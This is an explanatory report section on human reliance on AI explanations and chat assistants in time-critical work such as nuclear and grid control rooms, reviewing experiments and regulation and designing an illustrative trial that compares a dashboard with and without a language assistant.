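The format of an explanation can also vary within a single chat system. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four formats on 22 general practitioners diagnosing simulated patients with lung disease. The doctors studied each case for up to 90 seconds before seeing the AI's diagnosis, then opened an explanation and chose from three possible answers. Each doctor made 40 diagnoses, using all four formats with both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the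 AI.

| Explanation format | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 | 6.9 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 | 8.4 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 | 7.3 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 | 7.9 | 4.17 |

Format significantly affected time, workload and trust, but not accuracy. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, and more of them (eight) preferred it than any other format. Some said it was familiar from other chat systems and kept the full clinical context. Yet the doctors reported a significantly lower workload with the decision tree. Choosing the format by trust alone would therefore have given them more work without measurably improving accuracy.

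The accuracy result is weak evidence that format makes no difference, because the doctors had little room to improve. They made about 31 wrong diagnoses in 880, between 6 and 10 with each format. Even with the less reliable AI, they were right 95.5% of the time. Harder cases might show a difference between the formats. The study didn't test a dashboard. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of these formats was better than no explanation.

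### Remedies that researchers have tested

In the loan experiment, He and colleagues designed the evaluative chat to reduce over-reliance. It sent people back to the features behind their first decision so that they would compare their own reasoning with the AI's, much as cognitive forcing does. The chat didn't significantly improve appropriate reliance or change trust, and RSR was 0.26, compared with 0.23 in the ordinary button chat. The prompts showed people how the AI treated the features they had chosen, which may have given them more reasons to adopt its view without giving them new evidence about the applicant.

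Changing the wording or content of answers looks more promising, though the evidence comes mostly from general question answering. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied less on a language model that expressed uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") and rejected more incorrect answers when they could see sources. Questions that prompted people to reason about an answer also helped them spot flawed claims.

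Each of these changes has a drawback. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes that language models' expressions of uncertainty are often poorly calibrated, so a hedge may appear on a correct answer and be missing from an incorrect one. Citations can raise trust even when the source only weakly supports the claim, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). Marusich and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which a permanent disclaimer tended to improve appropriate reliance, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions.

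A designer can also stop the language model from describing the evidence at all. In the assistant built by Barbu and colleagues, the model interprets the question and selects which explanation to run, but never receives the result. The software displays the result in a fixed template, so the model can't misstate a number or add a causal claim. They designed it this way mainly to protect patient data and have not tested whether it reduces over-reliance. Participants sometimes received ranked tables when they wanted a direct answer.

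## Language assistants in time-critical work and control rooms

During an upset, a plant keeps changing, so an answer that is correct when it arrives can be wrong by the time the operator acts on it. In the loan and medical experiments, by contrast, the case stayed the same however long people took to read about it.

### Reading while the plant changes

In the reactor example, the operator has eight minutes to decide. Suppose typing a question takes 20 seconds, the reply takes 10 seconds to arrive and reading it takes 30. That one question uses an eighth of the available time. If the software took its readings when the operator pressed Enter, they are 40 seconds old when the operator finishes reading. A reactor heating up by 3°C a minute is by then 2°C hotter than the temperature in the answer, whereas a chart would have kept updating.

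For most of that minute the operator is also looking at the chat window, where a new alarm may not appear, and can't adjust a valve while typing. In *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants*, Van Dam (2025) points out that people can make two familiar clicks almost without thinking, but putting a request into words takes considerable effort.

Speech would free operators' hands and eyes, but it would compete with conversations between them. Afzal and colleagues found that operators talk to each other more often during unexpected events.

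An assistant can still save time overall if finding the information by hand is slow enough. In one nuclear simulator, one navigation sequence took 11 consecutive screen interactions. An assistant that opened the right display on request could well be faster, especially if the operator read the live values on that display instead of a description of them.

### A search-and-rescue experiment

In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) measured where people looked while using a language assistant in a computer game. Their 13 participants, recruited at Oklahoma State University, moved through rooms on a grid, avoided fire and rescued victims before they died. Each person played three trials in random order, two with an assistant and one without. A trial ended after 15 minutes or 1,000 moves, whichever came first.

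Participants asked for help by pressing a key instead of typing. The assistant then told them, for example, which victim to reach next and which way to go. Rescuing a living victim earned 10 points, choosing a decoy lost 10 and picking up a dead victim lost 20.

| Outcome | Change with the assistant | Standard error | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims rescued per move | +0.020 | 0.006 | < 0.01 |
| Total reward (points) | +267 | 90 | < 0.01 |
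| Victims saved (log scale) | +0.035 | 0.206 | 0.90 |
| Viewing time on the game | −0.184 | 0.023 | < 0.0001 |
| Viewing time on the chat | +0.092 | 0.016 | < 0.0001 |

The q column gives p-values corrected for the number of tests. With the assistant, people earned more points and saved more victims per move, but not significantly more victims in total. The effect on the total is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from about 30% fewer victims saved to 55% more.

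If people rescued about the same number of victims but more per move, they must have made fewer moves, probably because asking questions and reading answers took up some of the 15 minutes. These pauses did little harm because victims lost health with each move, not with each second. In a real rescue or a failing plant, the same pauses would do harm, so the gain per move probably overstates how useful the assistant would be there.

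The clearest finding is the shift in gaze away from the game. If the viewing figures are shares of the same total, which the paper doesn't state, only half of the time lost from the game went to the chat window. Pupil size also varied more with the assistant, which Oveisi and Manjunatha interpret as a sign of higher mental load or arousal, but looking back and forth between a game and a chat window of different brightness could have the same effect.

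The experiment can't separate the value of the advice from the value of extra information. Victims' health was normally hidden, and asking the assistant revealed it for five seconds. The scores suggest that seeing this information mattered a great deal. The number of rescues barely changed, so most of the extra 267 points probably came from avoided penalties, equivalent to about 13 fewer dead victims or 27 fewer decoys per trial. A plain button that showed who was still alive might have produced much of the gain without a language model.

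Oveisi and Manjunatha also report that when participants had the assistant, viewing time on the game fell less for "experts" (by about 0.07) than for "novices" (by 0.18). An algorithm had sorted participants into these groups by how well they tracked moving objects and found a target shape among similar ones, and none of the experts were trained rescuers. The paper describes the experts as verifying the advice and the novices as relying on it passively, but gaze alone can't establish that. The researchers also never gave deliberately wrong advice, so nobody knows whether looking at the game more would have helped the experts catch an error.

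The assistant could give either a single sentence or a briefing of three or four sentences. The published analysis combines the two versions, so it does not show whether shorter answers keep people's eyes on the task, which designers would like to know.

### What nuclear plants use in late 2026

The assistants now spreading through American nuclear plants mostly search documents. Atomic Canyon, a California company, launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) with three industry organisations in August 2026, after a six-month pilot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes one part that answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports, and another that finds records of how plants dealt with similar problems. A third part, for troubleshooting, was still in development, with a pilot planned for later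 that year.

Adoption has been fast. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) cites a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted. Another supplier, Nuclearn, counts more than 65 US partners. The same report says the language models from both companies "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Burkett's *AI at work* (2025) reports that staff at the utility Southern Nuclear use AI agents for tasks such as reviewing plant performance figures.

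Tools such as NIVA, which help nuclear staff find documents, carry little risk that an answer will go out of date while someone reads it, because regulations don't change that quickly. A wrong account of a past fault may still lead an engineer to write a poor maintenance plan, but the engineer usually has time to check the original record, and colleagues may review the plan before anyone acts on it. A control room operator in an alarm flood has neither the time to check nor a review before acting. Widespread use of NIVA is therefore good evidence that nuclear staff want help finding documents, but almost no evidence of how a chat assistant would perform during a plant upset.

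Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported in October 2026 that Nuclearn had announced a plan to work with GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators, and use simulator data to build decision support for nuclear plant operators. The product was not yet in service.

Outside the nuclear industry, the GridOptions tool for power grids advises on control but doesn't hold a conversation. Fu and Gabriel's assistant for gas plants answers questions but doesn't read live plant data.

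### Assistants that read live data

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Texas A&M University connected GPT-4o to a physical model of a small reactor. The rig has three loops of circulating fluid and a dummy control rod moved by a motor. Four electric heaters, rather than nuclear fuel, supply up to 15.7 kilowatts of heat. When someone asks a question, the software sends GPT-4o the current temperatures, pressures and flows, along with a forecast from a digital twin (a simulation matched to the rig), all as text.

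The model thus answers from a snapshot of the readings. In one test, the researchers roughly doubled the heating power, and temperatures took 280 seconds to cover 95% of their rise. If the rise was exponential, as the researchers describe it, nearly half of it happened in the first minute. An answer based on readings from the start of that minute would have been well out of date by the end.

The published example starts with the rig idle. The user wants more power and asks GPT-4o to analyse the present state, forecast the next one and point out any risks. The model notes that the control rod is fully inserted, advises moving it gradually to the forecast position and lists the temperature limits to watch. Lim and colleagues count this as a success, and the advice is reasonable.

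GPT-4o described the present state less well. It compared the idle rig with the forecast for higher power and concluded that power was "significantly lower than expected" and that heat generation was insufficient. Nothing was wrong. The power was low because nobody had raised it yet. An operator in a hurry could read the answer as a warning that the heaters were failing. GPT-4o also repeated the forecast heating power of 5.33 kilowatts without a margin of error, although the true value was 5.00 kilowatts and the twin's forecast of electrical output was 42% too low.

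Lim and colleagues praise the model for recommending 5% steps with 30-second pauses, but the printed answer only says to adjust the rod gradually. The detailed steps may come from another run. Lim and colleagues also report that the model flagged impossible readings, such as negative flows, but they do not give the number of attempts. They conclude that the language interface reduces cognitive load, but they did not measure this in an experiment with operators. The testbed shows that a model can receive live readings and produce a mostly sensible answer, and newer models might well avoid the mistake about the idle rig. It is still unknown whether people operate the rig better with the answers.

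Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) came closer to a control room trial in *NuHF-Claw*, which used a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. The system they designed estimates the operator's workload and chance of error as well as the state of the plant. If the estimated risk is low, the system may help with minor navigation between screens. If the risk is high, it can only make suggestions, with an explanation of the risk, and the operator must approve any action.

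The participants were graduate students in nuclear science who worked through shutdown procedures. The paper gives their number first as three and later as six. It reports that predicted action times closely matched the students' recorded times, but it doesn't compare their performance with and without the assistant. Speed is also a problem, because using a language model to estimate the chance of human error takes up to 150 seconds, nearly a third of the eight minutes in the reactor example. The design also adds an explanation and an approval step when it classifies the operator as overloaded, which is when the operator has the least time for them.

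### Regulators and licensed operators

A limited search of preprints and news reports found no trial of a language assistant with licensed control room operators. A wider search might find one, and companies may have run trials without publishing them. The public evidence for using these assistants during upsets so far comes from tests with students, demonstrations and results from slower work.

The US nuclear regulator seems to think its existing rules can cover much of what AI does. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (Nextgov, 2025) quotes Matt Dennis, a data scientist at the agency, as saying that a review had found the regulations flexible enough to adapt. By September 2025, Dennis was presenting recommendations on whether to develop new guidance (*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, 2025). Nuclear Engineering International lists gaps in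 the regulator's guides, including training and human factors engineering, the areas that matter most for an assistant that advises operators.

The NRC was still discussing the subject a year later, when it held a public workshop in September 2026 on regulatory and technical considerations for AI across the nuclear sector. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes a project in which specialists worked through a mock case for AI that monitors a plant in real time. This is useful preparation, but it can't show how operators would respond to the AI's advice.

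### Commands that wait for confirmation

An assistant that can change settings needs a safeguard against misunderstood commands. Van Dam proposes a two-stage process for control rooms. The assistant first states how it has understood the command and what it intends to do, and the display highlights the intended change. The assistant then acts only if the operator explicitly confirms. This process would be most useful for commands that affect several pieces of equipment at once, which are tedious to carry out by hand and easy to misinterpret.

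Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, gave five language models the same 50 typed commands for an industrial controller with two numerical settings and two text fields. GPT-5 wrote the commands, and no operators took part. All five models made errors. The three GPT-5 models scored 96% to 98%, and the two models that can run on local hardware scored 90%.

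The researchers marked 15 of the 250 attempts as wrong. In one, a model asked the user to confirm its interpretation, which would often be the right thing to do in a control room. In each of the other 14, a model changed a setting incorrectly, and one of these attempts involved two kinds of error.

| Error | Times | Would a preview of the new value reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong execution, mostly a missing minus sign | 9 | Yes |
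| Same command carried out twice | 3 | Only if each confirmation permits a single change |
| Verb misread, such as "drop 5" taken as "set to 5" | 2 | Yes |
| Wrong function, adding 30 instead of setting 30 | 1 | Yes |

The last column is an assessment of van Dam's proposal, not a result from the experiment. The assessment assumes that the preview comes from the instruction the software is about to carry out. In one case, GPT-5 was told to reduce the motor speed by 10 and raised it by 10 instead. If the assistant had restated the request in words, it might well have written "I will reduce the speed by 10", and the operator would have unknowingly confirmed an increase. A display showing "Motor speed: 100 → 110" would have exposed the mistake.

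When an operator corrects a request, for example by asking for a flow of 50 and then saying "No, 40", the software has to replace the pending command instead of adding another. In Van Dam's design, the model marks whether each request updates the current action or starts a new one. This helps only if the model marks the request correctly, so the screen should also show which commands are still waiting.

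Requiring confirmation adds a step to every action, and an operator who has approved fifty correct previews may approve the next one without reading it. One compromise is to let the assistant open charts and procedures immediately and require confirmation only for changes to the plant. Even then, an operator who already knows which valve to move will often be quicker using the ordinary controls.

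Van Dam's evaluation tested how well language models handled requests, but not whether operators notice a wrong preview. Hofmann and colleagues later connected a spoken version to a working spray-coating machine, but in their example the machine describes an action only after carrying it out. They suggest designers could add human approval. A useful test would mix a few wrong previews with many correct ones while alarms kept arriving, and count how many of the wrong ones operators confirmed.

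## Designing a trial that can tell two interfaces apart

Suppose a grid company is deciding whether to add a language assistant to its control room dashboard. Its operators manage congestion, which means keeping the current on each power line low enough that the line doesn't overheat. They can reconnect lines at a substation, tell generators to produce more or less, or draw on batteries. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes an AI model that recommends such actions, with the predicted effect and a confidence figure. The operator can accept the recommendation, ask for more information, or simulate another action.

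In this example, the company already shows these recommendations on its dashboard. The trial must test whether operators decide better when they can also question an assistant. A decision counts as safe if it clears the overload in time, overloads no other line and leaves the grid able to survive the loss of any one further line or generator. Several actions can meet that standard, so operators aren't penalised for choosing a different one from the researchers. The trial numbers below are illustrative.

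### Four conditions

| Condition | Readings and simulation tool | Recommendation | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Yes | No | No |
| Dashboard | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dashboard and assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI alone | No operator | Carried out automatically | No |

The main comparison is between the dashboard with and without the assistant, and both versions need the same information. Anything the assistant can look up must also be somewhere on the dashboard, and if the assistant can run a simulation, operators without it need a way to run the same one. Otherwise a gain might come from the extra data, as it may have in the search-and-rescue game. Even if the company sees the extra data as part of what it would be buying, adding that data to the dashboard may be a cheaper way to get the same benefit, so the assistant should have to outperform a dashboard that already has it.

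The no-advice condition shows whether the recommendations help. Without it, the company could pick the better of two interfaces that both make operators perform worse. The AI-alone score shows whether operators improve on the model's advice or only follow it more often.

Researchers should also ask the assistant for its own recommendation in every case and score it separately, because it may contradict the model. They have to use the same version of the language model throughout, because if the supplier updates it partway through, the remaining cases test a different product.

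### Operators, simulator and scenarios

The participants should be qualified operators from control rooms like the one that would use the assistant. Of the 25 control room papers that Mancuso and colleagues examined closely, only 11 involved users in assessing the system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) sets out how the agency reviews control room designs, and much of it applies equally well to grid control rooms. It recommends licensed operators over trainers or engineers, and it excludes anyone who helped design the system, took part in an earlier evaluation or belongs to a crew chosen for its good performance.

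The simulator should reproduce the whole control room, including displays that the scenarios don't require, because neighbouring screens affect how people use the ones they need. It should also reproduce delays, so if the assistant will run on modest local hardware and take ten seconds to reply, it should take ten seconds in the trial.

The trial needs two kinds of scenario because no single kind can measure everything. In the first, each operator works through 40 short cases per interface, each taking about six minutes. The operator decides from the readings, then sees the recommendation (and can use the assistant, if there is one) and decides again. This provides the measures of reliance that depend on a first decision. The first decisions also give a rough no-advice score, but operators who know that help is coming may not try as hard, so a separate block of cases without advice is safer.

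An operator on shift doesn't have to commit to an answer first, and an assistant may be most useful while the operator is still working out what is wrong. The second kind of scenario therefore runs for an hour and doesn't require a first decision. Other alarms arrive, and test staff play the field crews and neighbouring control rooms, giving scripted answers to likely questions. The NRC warns against choosing too many scenarios that are easy to run, familiar or likely to end well. Its list of conditions to include contains failed sensors, lost displays, faults that no procedure fully covers, and a sudden burst of signals after a quiet spell.

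### Producing wrong advice

Operators may too easily spot bad recommendations that researchers write themselves. Tjhay and colleagues describe a more realistic method, which they developed to test AI models rather than people. Their software alters the data that the model receives but not the simulated grid itself, so the model bases its advice on false readings. The software picks a reading at random and either sets it to zero, like a missing measurement, or multiplies it by a random factor. The disturbance lasts 30 minutes on average.

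Many disturbances will leave the advice unchanged or still safe, so researchers would have to run each recommendation through the simulator and keep only those that fail. Operators must also be able to catch the error, so a second measurement that conflicts with the false one has to be available in both conditions.

The assistant will make mistakes of its own, such as misreading a question or reporting the wrong line's load. These errors can occur in only one condition, but researchers should leave them in because they are part of the system the company would install. Researchers should also record every answer and check it against the data afterwards.

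### How many wrong recommendations?

Self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct first answers that an operator keeps when the advice is wrong. It is hard to measure from a few cases, because an operator with only three such cases can score only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Coarse scores make the trial need more people. Suppose operators' true self-reliance averages 0.5 and varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.20. With *k* usable cases each, the variance of the measured scores is:

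0.20² + (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.20²) / *k*

The first term is real variation between people and the second is noise from having few cases. The variance is 0.11 with three cases and 0.0575 with twelve. By the sample-size formula below, a trial to detect a difference of 0.15 between two separate groups needs 77 people per group with three cases each, or 41 with twelve. Adding wrong-advice cases can therefore replace many participants, but a case is usable only if the operator is right at first. If that holds for three-quarters of them, twelve wrong recommendations leave nine usable cases.

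Good systems are seldom wrong, so a trial needs many real cases to capture enough failures. If the model fails in 2% of real cases, 40 cases will contain 0.8 failures on average, and collecting twelve would take 600 cases, or 60 hours per operator on each interface. Putting twelve failures into 40 cases avoids this but raises the error rate to 30%. Operators will probably notice and check more than they would on shift. The comparison between interfaces is still valid if the extra checking affects both equally, but it may not, because an assistant that makes checking easier mostly helps people who are already inclined to check.

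One compromise is to use a realistic error rate throughout training, so that operators start the trial with a realistic impression of the model, and to report separately whether they accept the first wrong recommendation in the trial. That response is the closest the trial gets to behavior on an ordinary shift. But it gives only one yes-or-no result per person, and distinguishing a 50% acceptance rate from 30% takes about 91 people per group, so in most trials it can only be supporting evidence.

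A high error rate also distorts overall accuracy, and this can reverse the result.

| | Dashboard | Dashboard and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safe decisions when the advice is right | 90% | 93% |
| Safe decisions when the advice is wrong | 50% | 40% |
| Overall, with 30% of advice wrong | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Overall, with 2% of advice wrong | 89.2% | 91.9% |

In these invented results, the dashboard alone is slightly better in the trial, but the assistant would be better in service. Researchers should therefore report results for right and wrong advice separately, then weight them by the error rate the company expects. The weighted figure is only an estimate, because operators' behaviour may depend on the error rate. It also counts every unsafe decision equally. Mussi and colleagues describe an operator who trusts the AI too much during an emergency and fails to intervene manually, which could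 lead to cascading failures and widespread outages. A few extra mistakes of that sort could outweigh many small improvements.

### One interface each, or both?

Giving each person only one interface keeps the comparison clean, since nobody can carry over what they learned from the other. The cost is that people differ a great deal in skill, and those differences can hide the effect of the interface. For two separate groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

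*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. If operators' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *d* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

If everyone uses both interfaces, each person serves as their own comparison, and the trial needs a total of 15.7 × (1 − *r*) / *d*² people, where *r* is the correlation between people's scores on the two interfaces.

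| Difference (*d*) | Two groups, people in each | Two groups, total | Everyone uses both, total (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 350 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 50 | 13 |

An exact calculation adds about one person per group, or two when everyone uses both interfaces. With 19 people per group, as in the drone study, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Few changes to an interface are likely to have an effect that large, so a study of that size will usually miss a moderate benefit or harm.

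The grid company would do better to give every operator both interfaces, because qualified operators are scarce. However, the first session may affect the second. An operator may learn from the assistant which readings to compare and then do this unaided when using the dashboard, which would make the dashboard look better than it is. Wrong advice in the first session may also make the operator warier in the second. Half the operators should therefore start with each interface, with different but equally difficult cases in each session and at least a week between sessions. Researchers can also compare only the first sessions, which avoids carry-over but has far less statistical power.

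### When the crew decides together

Control room operators often work together, and an assistant may change how they do so. One operator might read its answer aloud, so that three people rely on the same source, or operators might ask the assistant questions they would previously have asked a colleague. The hour-long scenarios should therefore use whole crews.

The crew then counts as one participant, however many people are in it. Detecting a difference of 0.8 takes about 13 crews if each uses both interfaces, or 39 people in crews of three. Counting them as 39 participants would overstate the evidence.

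With so few crews, random assignment can easily give one interface the more experienced people or the easier scenarios. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios to crews at random unless there are a great many crews, and recommends balancing the scenarios deliberately. The company could pair crews with similar experience and draw lots within each pair to decide which crew starts with the assistant.

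### Measures, analysis and decision rule

The main measure is the share of safe decisions, weighted by the expected error rate. The company also needs a limit on how often operators follow wrong advice, since a better average could hide a serious increase in those errors. The NRC separates pass/fail measures like these from diagnostic ones, which help explain the result. Here those would include workload, situation awareness, missed alarms and the time operators spend finding and arranging displays.

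Before the trial starts, the company could commit to installing the assistant only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The 95% confidence interval for the gain in safe decisions is entirely above zero.
- The 95% confidence interval for the change in wrong advice followed excludes an increase of 10 percentage points or more.

The second condition is stricter than finding no significant difference. Suppose operators using the assistant follow wrong advice 3 points more often, with an interval from −6 to +12. The difference isn't significant, but the data are compatible with an increase of 12 points, so the assistant fails the condition.

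Ruling out harm takes more people than many trials have. With twelve wrong recommendations per interface, the variance of 0.0575 from the earlier example and a correlation of 0.5, the company needs about 46 operators, even if the assistant does no harm. Forty-eight operators would form 16 crews of three, which is also enough for the crew scenarios. Each operator would spend eight hours on the short cases alone. A single control room could hardly spare that many people for so long, so several companies might have to share the trial. A smaller trial could still find a large problem, but it couldn't show that the assistant is safe.

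Researchers can calculate one difference between the interfaces for each operator and test the 48 differences, adjusting for which interface came first. Testing every decision as if it came from a different person would be a mistake, one the refinery study probably made. Researchers can also model individual decisions if the model allows for differences between operators, crews and cases. Whoever scores the decisions shouldn't know which interface the operator used. The NRC recommends that the validation team have no part in the design and that someone other than the original analysts check the results.

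### Practice, novelty and long-term use

Operators may have used their dashboard for ten years and the assistant for an hour, so an immediate comparison would partly measure familiarity. The NRC recommends training people until their performance barely changes from one attempt to the next, and testing for this before the trial begins. Training should cover the ordinary work but not the trial's own scenarios. A small pilot with other operators can show how long the training takes.

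Stable performance doesn't rule out novelty effects. Operators may ask a new assistant questions out of curiosity and later stop, or they may check its answers carefully at first and stop after months without an error. They may also learn where it tends to fail and get better at using it. A trial of a few days can't show which of these will happen. Mancuso and colleagues call for longer evaluations.

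If the assistant passes, the company could introduce it to a few crews at a time, in random order, and compare crews that have it with those still waiting. Control-room logs will show how much operators use it but will contain too few wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance. To measure that, operators would have to return to the simulator, perhaps after three and twelve months, for new cases in which the assistant gives wrong advice. One session should have the assistant switched off, to test whether operators can still manage without it.

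The NRC similarly expects a plan for monitoring the first period of operation after a control room change. The plan covers familiarity with the new equipment, habits from the old interface that cause errors on the new one, and unexpected effects on teamwork. The NRC also notes that people under stress often prefer the displays they know. Operators may therefore not use an assistant in an emergency, even if they use it happily on quiet days.

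### What regulators require

In American nuclear plants, the nearest equivalent to this trial is integrated system validation. Crews run scenarios on a simulator to show that the equipment, software, procedures and people together can operate the plant safely. NUREG-0711 is guidance for the NRC's reviewers, not law. The current revision dates from 2012, and the NRC still referred to it in its January 2026 companion guidelines on interface design.

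Integrated system validation tests whether a design is good enough, not whether it is better than another. The pass mark can come from an engineering requirement, expert judgement or the performance of earlier systems. A dashboard with an assistant and one without could both pass, which would not answer the grid company's question. Using the existing dashboard's performance as the pass mark would make validation more like a comparative trial.

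European aviation guidance covers explanations in more detail. EASA (2026) advises that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, which is hard to judge without scenarios in which the system fails. The agency's 2024 guidance separates explanations for people using a system during operations from those for developers and investigators. This makes sense because a controller has only seconds to read an explanation that an investigator can study for days. The agency proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and a third issue of its guidance in June 2026. Both were still proposals in September 2026.

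Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028.

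It is less clear whether the grid assistant would count as high-risk. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. According to the regulation's introductory text, systems intended solely to assist users or improve performance do not have a safety function. Article 14 may therefore not cover an assistant that only finds procedures, but it more plausibly covers one that recommends how to stop a line overheating. Tjhay and colleagues treat congestion management as a high-risk task. Systems on the market before the deadline generally get a grace period while their design stays the same, but replacing the language model could well end it.

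Even where Article 14 applies, it sets no maximum rate for following wrong advice and prescribes no particular trial. Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question how far effective human oversight is feasible. The company would have to choose its own limit, such as the 10 percentage points above, and justify it by the damage a wrong decision could do to its grid.
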